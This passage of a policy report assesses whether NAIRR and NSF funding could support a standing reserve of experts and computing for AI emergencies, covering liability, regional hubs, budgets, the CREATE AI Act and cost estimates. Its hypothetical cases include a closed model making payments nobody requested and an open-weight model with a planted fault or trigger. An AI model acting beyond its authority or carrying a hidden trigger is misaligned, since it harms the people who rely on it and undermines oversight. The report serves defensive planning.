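The experts would also need protection from lawsuits. In 2020 the consortium's members agreed not to hold one another liable, but this could not bind outsiders. In case B, an expert might advise officials that the model was unsafe, and the developer might sue her over lost customers. If she approved a repair that later failed, a customer might sue her. A written agreement should state who would defend her and pay any damages if she acted in good faith. Without one, a cautious university lawyer would probably tell her not to take part.

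Practice exercises would show which people on the roster can do the work quickly. An organiser could plant a hidden fault in an open-weight model, give several teams a day to find it, and record where they lost time. The NAIRR annual meeting would be convenient for this, since over 600 researchers, educators, students and resource providers attended in March 2026. A scheduled exercise would not test whether people answer the phone, so officials would also need to make a few unannounced calls each year.

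Even a well-run roster would have gaps. Many academics probably lack security clearances, so they could not work with classified evidence. Few have studied the internals of companies' newest models, because the companies do not release the weights.

### What the regional hubs would add

On July 31, 2026, NSF opened a competition that could increase the number of computing staff. It will initially support up to 10 State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are groups of universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropies that pool money for AI computing. The partners must pay for the machines, while NSF will fund coordination, teaching and some of the staff who make the machines usable.

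*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), the call for proposals, lists systems administrators, storage architects, cybersecurity specialists, network and software engineers, and user support experts among the staff NSF will fund. Hubs must give priority to "AI for science facilitators", who advise researchers on software and help them use it, much like Pittsburgh's collaborators. NSF also encourages hubs to employ students, who would gain experience but should not be the only people on duty in an emergency.

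The call does not set staff numbers. NSF expects to spend $40 million to $100 million on awards that typically last five years. If 60 percent of that went to technical staff costing $160,000 a year each, including benefits, it would pay for about 30 to 75 people across all the hubs. The actual number will depend on what the winning universities propose and how much they spend on teaching.

These people would mainly provide more of the help that computing centers already offer. They could install a failing model, isolate it from the internet and keep thousands of tests running. The cybersecurity specialists might also help collect logs. A hub might not employ anyone who studies why language models misbehave, though its universities might.

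The hubs' locations could be useful in case A, where hospitals and public agencies in many states run the faulty model. NSF will fund only one hub in each state or region, and strongly encourages state governments to take part. Hub staff may therefore know whom to call at a nearby hospital or state agency, while staff at a supercomputing center across the country may not.

The call requires hubs to plan how they will share resources and experience with NAIRR. NSF also encourages hubs with their own machines to connect them to national networks, so that they can "surge" beyond their local capacity. NSF uses "surge" to mean extra computing for research, and the call includes no emergency duty. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so the hubs have yet to hire any new staff. NSF plans to fund the hubs through cooperative agreements, and it could invite the winners to name a few people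 for a roster before they sign the agreements.

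## Whether the funding can support a reserve

Most of a reserve's cost comes in years when nothing goes wrong. In case A, the faulty open-weight coding model, 50 GPUs for the full 72 hours would cost only $10,800 at $3 per GPU-hour. Paying people to answer the phone, run exercises and keep spare machines ready costs far more, and it has to be done every year. NAIRR's funding is less steady than these costs, because NSF pays for it out of a budget that Congress sets annually, and no law requires NSF or Congress to keep it going.

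### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million award

The NAIRR Task Force estimated in 2023 that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years, or about $433 million a year. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years. The rest would fund the operating entity, at $55 million to $65 million a year.

NSF started the pilot with much less. In its call for bids to run the operations center, NSF says it "leveraged and expanded" its existing investments in supercomputers, networks and user support, while partners contributed resources in kind. This let the pilot open quickly, but it also makes NAIRR depend on machines whose funding has its own end dates. Funding for Neocortex and Bridges-2, for example, runs out in 2027.

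The largest new sum for NAIRR itself is the operations center's award, which Bruch gives as $35 million over five years, or an average of $7 million a year. Some press reports gave the amount as $35 million a year, which is five times too high. The error matters for a reserve because $7 million is 11 to 13 percent of the annual amount the task force wanted for an operating entity, while $35 million would be over half. The center has a narrower role than the task force's operating entity, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortage.

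If each employee costs $160,000 a year with benefits, the center's average annual budget of $7 million pays for about 43 people and nothing else. Keeping one person at an emergency desk day and night takes five full-time employees, or $800,000 a year, which is over 11 percent of that budget. Having staff on call at home would cost much less. NSF barred bidders from pledging their own money in their proposals, so San Diego could not offer to pay for such a desk in its bid.

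In June 2026 HPCwire reported remarks by NSF's Katie Antypas that others have summarised as a much larger figure, a $400 million increase for NAIRR. A one-year increase of that size is hard to believe. It would exceed the $249 million that NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which oversees NAIRR, spent in fiscal 2025 (NSF, 2026), and would cover almost all of the task force's average yearly budget for NAIRR. The $400 million more likely covers several years or a wider group of programmes, and anyone planning a reserve would be unwise to count on it.

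### Other money near NAIRR

NSF spends money on several related projects, but only some of it buys computers that investigators could use.

| Project | Amount | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Operations center | $35 million over five years | Coordination, web portal, user support |
| State and regional AI hubs | $40 million to $100 million, typically over five years | Coordination, teaching, technical staff |
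| Integrated Data Systems and Services | $83 million | Data infrastructure |
| Horizon | Almost $500 million planned | The new supercomputer in Texas |
| Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | $249 million in fiscal 2025 | About 380 awards of many kinds, excluding Horizon |

NSF announced the hubs as a $100 million initiative, but $100 million is the top of the range in its call for proposals. Granted AI, a company that helps applicants with grants, puts individual awards at $4 million to $12 million over five years. Ten awards at the maximum would cost $120 million, so some hubs would have to receive less. The programme would spend $8 million to $20 million a year nationwide.

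The hubs' partners must buy the machines, so a cut to NSF's budget would not directly take them away. A state that had paid for a computer might even want to use it in case A if its own hospitals were running the faulty model. But NSF would have less influence over a machine it had not bought, and the hub's technical staff would still depend partly on NSF funding.

The NSF awards for data systems could help researchers find and combine data, but they would be of little help in an investigation whose most important data are a company's private logs.

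Horizon is the largest investment in usable capacity. The Daily Texan (2026) reported in February that the project had received $247 million, about half the planned total, and that NSF would provide $72 million in fiscal 2026. This money comes from NSF's account for major equipment and construction and is separate from the $249 million. A reserve that included Horizon would therefore depend on two parts of NSF's budget.

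### NSF's budget from 2025 to 2027

Congress gave NSF $9.06 billion for fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, according to George Mason University. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed $3.9 billion, a cut of more than half. The Senate's appropriations committee instead recommended $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress settled on $8.75 billion, according to Griffin (2026) in *NSF in June 2026*, a post for Granted AI. That was about 3 percent less than in 2025.

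In April 2026 the administration again proposed a deep cut to NSF's budget. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) totals $4.86 billion, including $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. The remaining $3.96 billion is about 55 percent below the 2026 appropriation. Congress decides the final amount, and it rejected a similar proposal the year before.

A proposed budget cut can disrupt planning even if Congress rejects it. While lawmakers were deciding the 2026 budget, a computing center negotiating a five-year emergency commitment would have had to plan both for an annual NSF budget of $9 billion and for one of less than $4 billion. The center's lawyers would probably have insisted on a clause letting it withdraw if the funding stopped.

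NAIRR is in one of the better protected parts of the budget. The 2027 request has $655.23 million for AI, about a sixth of what NSF would have left after paying for the icebreaker. NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*, so AI would lose perhaps 6 percent or a little more, while the agency as a whole would lose over half. In its request for 2026, NSF also promised to keep supporting the pilot as a proof of concept for a "potential fully operational NAIRR".

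That priority may not protect the computers, because researchers in every science use them and the AI total also covers research grants, education and test facilities. If the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure took the same 55 percent cut as the agency, its $249 million would fall to about $113 million. NSF might well spare AI computers, but it would then have to cut networks, software or machines for other sciences more deeply, and NAIRR relies on some of those too.

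NSF can also lose money that Congress has approved. Congress labelled $234 million for NSF's construction account in 2025 emergency funding, and President Trump cancelled it after determining that it was not for emergency needs, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same account funds Horizon. NSF still planned to fund the project in 2026, so the cancellation did not end it.

Grants are vulnerable as well. Griffin reports that in April and May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, ended 1,752 NSF grants. He writes for a company with a commercial interest in applicants being worried, so his description of NSF as a transformed agency needs some caution. The terminations still matter for a reserve because a university that signed an emergency agreement would want to know what would happen to its duties if NSF ended the award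 that paid for them.

An emergency arrangement that relied on knowing the right person at NSF could stop working after an ordinary change in staff or programmes. In January 2026 NSF announced that Ed Walker would become the federal staff head of the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure and that Amy Walton would move to the front office of the directorate above it. NSF was also merging its funding competitions into fewer, broader programmes. The duty to answer an emergency call has to belong to a post, with funding to keep it filled.

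### What the CREATE AI Act would change

NSF plans to make NAIRR a "permanent" part of its research infrastructure after the pilot (Government Executive, 2026), but this plan doesn't give NAIRR permanent legal status. Payments to the operations center depend on its performance, NSF's priorities for NAIRR and the availability of funds. NSF will review the center after 24 months and can choose whether to renew the award for another five years.

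Congress normally supports a programme in two steps. An authorisation law creates it and may recommend an amount to spend. An appropriation then provides the money, usually for one year at a time. NAIRR has no authorisation law of its own, and the CREATE AI Act would give it one.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require the director of NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. A program management office inside the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure would write NAIRR's budget, coordinate contributions from agencies, states and companies, and hire outside organisations through open competition to run daily operations. NSF would publish an annual progress report. Much of this resembles the present arrangement, but NSF would have a legal duty to maintain it.

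The bill names no sum of money, so Congress could pass it and then appropriate so little that NAIRR could do little. By comparison, a separate House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even that amount would only be a recommendation to the lawmakers who write the yearly spending bills.

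The Senate bill gives NAIRR no emergency duty, but three of its provisions could make emergency work easier.

Employees of federal agencies could use NAIRR if they had a "demonstrable mission-need". An analyst at CISA, the agency that handles cyberattacks, could make a good case that finding the trigger in case A was part of her agency's mission. She would not have to present the investigation as academic research.

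The directors of NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could together declare other organisations eligible, such as a security company that had found the flaw. The bill sets no deadline for their decision, so they would need a way to make it within hours.

The program office could also charge fees, including cost-based charges for certain users, as long as some access stayed free and NAIRR's primary purpose remained research. Federal law normally requires agencies to pass money they collect to the Treasury, but the bill would let the office keep its fees and spend them on NAIRR without a further appropriation. If CISA paid $10,800 for case A, the office could use the money to replace the hours researchers had lost. Small payments like this would not pay for staff or spare machines in a year without an emergency.

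The Senate Commerce Committee approved the first version of the Act on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee followed in September, which made it ready for a vote in both chambers, Axios (2024) reported. Neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the House bill in March 2025. The new version invited private companies to help pay for NAIRR, according to Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025).

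The Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new challenges under the Trump administration. The warning was reasonable at the time, but that July the administration recommended a lasting NAIRR operation in its AI Action Plan. Finding time for a vote now seems a bigger obstacle than political opposition to NAIRR itself.

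In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the House bill, which then had 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action as of early September. The Senate version had not moved beyond its introduction by June, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill a third time. Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would act before then, according to her office.

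Obernolte could also pursue NAIRR through a larger bill. Roll Call reports that he and Representative Lori Trahan were working on a draft that would combine NAIRR and CAISI with safety rules for advanced models and limits on many state AI laws. NAIRR might pass Congress more easily in a large package than in a bill of its own, but the package would also draw a programme with almost no declared opponents into a bitter argument about the powers of the states.

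### The yearly cost of being ready

The 2021 blueprint for the National Strategic Computing Reserve offers a formula for estimating costs. In it, the National Science and Technology Council estimated that a program office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform $2 million. The Council also wanted agencies to have 20 percent more computing capacity than they normally needed.

The simplest way to apply this to NAIRR is to take one-fifth of the $249 million that the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure spent in fiscal 2025, which is $49.8 million. Adding $2 million for the office and $2 million for the platform, counted here as a yearly cost, gives a total of about $54 million a year.

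This is an upper bound for the machines that the office funds, because much of the $249 million is not spent on computing. The office made about 380 award actions that year, averaging $655,000 each, which is too little to buy a supercomputer. It spent $146 million through standard grants and $103 million through cooperative agreements, the type of award NSF uses for its university supercomputers. If all the computing money was in the cooperative agreements, an extra fifth would cost $20.6 million and the total would drop to about $25 million. The true figure could be lower still, because some of those agreements also pay for services.

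A reserve for AI emergencies would need more of only some kinds of machine. NAIRR's January 2026 list includes 1,360 H100-class chips, and renting one-fifth that number (272) all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $7.1 million. The office and platform would bring the total to just over $11 million.

| Version of the reserve | What it would pay for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation only | Office and platform | $4 million |
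| Renting in emergencies | Office, platform, and 1,000 GPUs for 72 hours four times a year | $4.9 million |
| Spare AI chips | Office, platform, and 272 H100-class chips all year | $11 million |
| One-fifth more of what cooperative agreements buy | Office, platform, and extra capacity | $25 million |
| One-fifth more of all the office's spending | Office, platform, and extra capacity | $54 million |

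None of these estimates includes Horizon. Adding 800 chips to its 4,000 would cost $21 million a year if they rented for the same price as older chips, and they would probably cost more. The estimates also leave out the experts. A retainer of $10,000 a year for each of the 47 people on the hypothetical roster described earlier would add $470,000. The Council's figures also date from 2021, and salaries have risen since. The $2 million for the office would pay for 12 people at $160,000 each, which seems enough to keep agreements up to date and hold exercises, but too few if they also had to be on duty every night.

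Whether existing funding can cover the reserve depends largely on whether it costs closer to $4 million or $54 million. The higher figure is nearly eight times the operations center's average yearly award and about 8 percent of what NSF requested for AI in 2027, so Congress would almost certainly have to provide it as new money. NSF could plausibly find $4 million by rearranging existing programmes, but the center could not absorb that amount itself because it is more than half of its budget.

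The cost of spare capacity looks smaller when researchers use it between emergencies, as the Council intended. If officials called up the extra chips for 72 hours every month, researchers would still have them for 90 percent of the year. Most of the money would then support research that Congress might have wanted to fund anyway. The saving disappears if NSF merely relabels existing machines as reserve capacity, because researchers would gain nothing and lose time in each emergency.

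A shrinking budget would encourage NSF to count the reserve's machines as its ordinary supply. The pressure would be heavy in the example of a 55 percent cut, where the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure would lose about $136 million and a $50 million reserve fund would replace little more than a third of the loss.

### Whether an emergency role would secure the money

Opponents of a standby role can argue that funding this uncertain rules out a reserve altogether, because a reserve that might close without anyone at CISA noticing could be worse than none. Officials who believe they have a reserve may stop making other arrangements. In case B, where a closed model makes payments nobody requested, they would then discover on the first morning that the program office had lost its staff the previous spring.

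Uncertain funding is a serious objection to keeping spare machines, which take years to buy and need steady money to run. It is a weaker objection to an arrangement limited to preparation, because signed access agreements and tested software would remain somewhat useful for a while after the funding stopped. Phone numbers and accounts would go out of date within months, but an annual test call from CISA would show whether anyone still answered, at almost no cost.

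Supporters can argue that serving as a reserve could make NAIRR's funding more secure. The funding is insecure partly because NAIRR's benefits are spread across hundreds of research projects, and any one lawmaker will defend only a few of them. A visible role in protecting hospitals and businesses might win support from members of Congress who care more about security than university research. It could also persuade agencies with larger budgets to contribute.

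The evidence for this hope is mixed. Lawmakers seem willing to spend more on AI security. The House committee that approved the CREATE AI Act also voted unanimously to authorise double the $10 million that CAISI could receive in 2026. Obernolte thought even that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year. Roll Call reports that he withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. A reserve with a detailed budget might have a stronger case for funding.

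Other evidence suggests that an emergency or security purpose does not reliably attract funding. The National Strategic Computing Reserve had an emergency purpose from the start and began soon after a pandemic in which shared computing had attracted wide support, but it still has only a pilot office. The $234 million that Congress labelled as emergency funding was lost because the president disagreed with the label. CAISI has a security mission, but it still had only a small budget in 2026.

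NAIRR has also won support as a research programme. Obernolte told the committee that, without it, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The House Science Committee likewise describes the bill as a way to widen access to computing and data. In the same session, the committee addressed AI failures through a different bill, which would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking them. One amendment to the CREATE AI Act would still help a reserve by making NAIRR's resources interoperable, so that investigators could move their tests more easily from a busy machine to a free one.

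An emergency role could even cost NAIRR money. Lawmakers might assign the duty without funding it, as they often do with small agencies, and NSF would have to take staff time away from researchers. If NAIRR then performed badly in its first emergency, perhaps because a company had refused to hand over its logs, critics could use the failure against the whole programme.

NSF could limit that risk by asking other agencies to help pay for readiness before it accepts the role. Four large agencies, including NSF, already belong to the reserve's pilot office. If they split the $4 million annual cost of preparation equally, each would pay $1 million a year. If one withdrew, the other three could keep the office open by each paying about $333,000 more a year.
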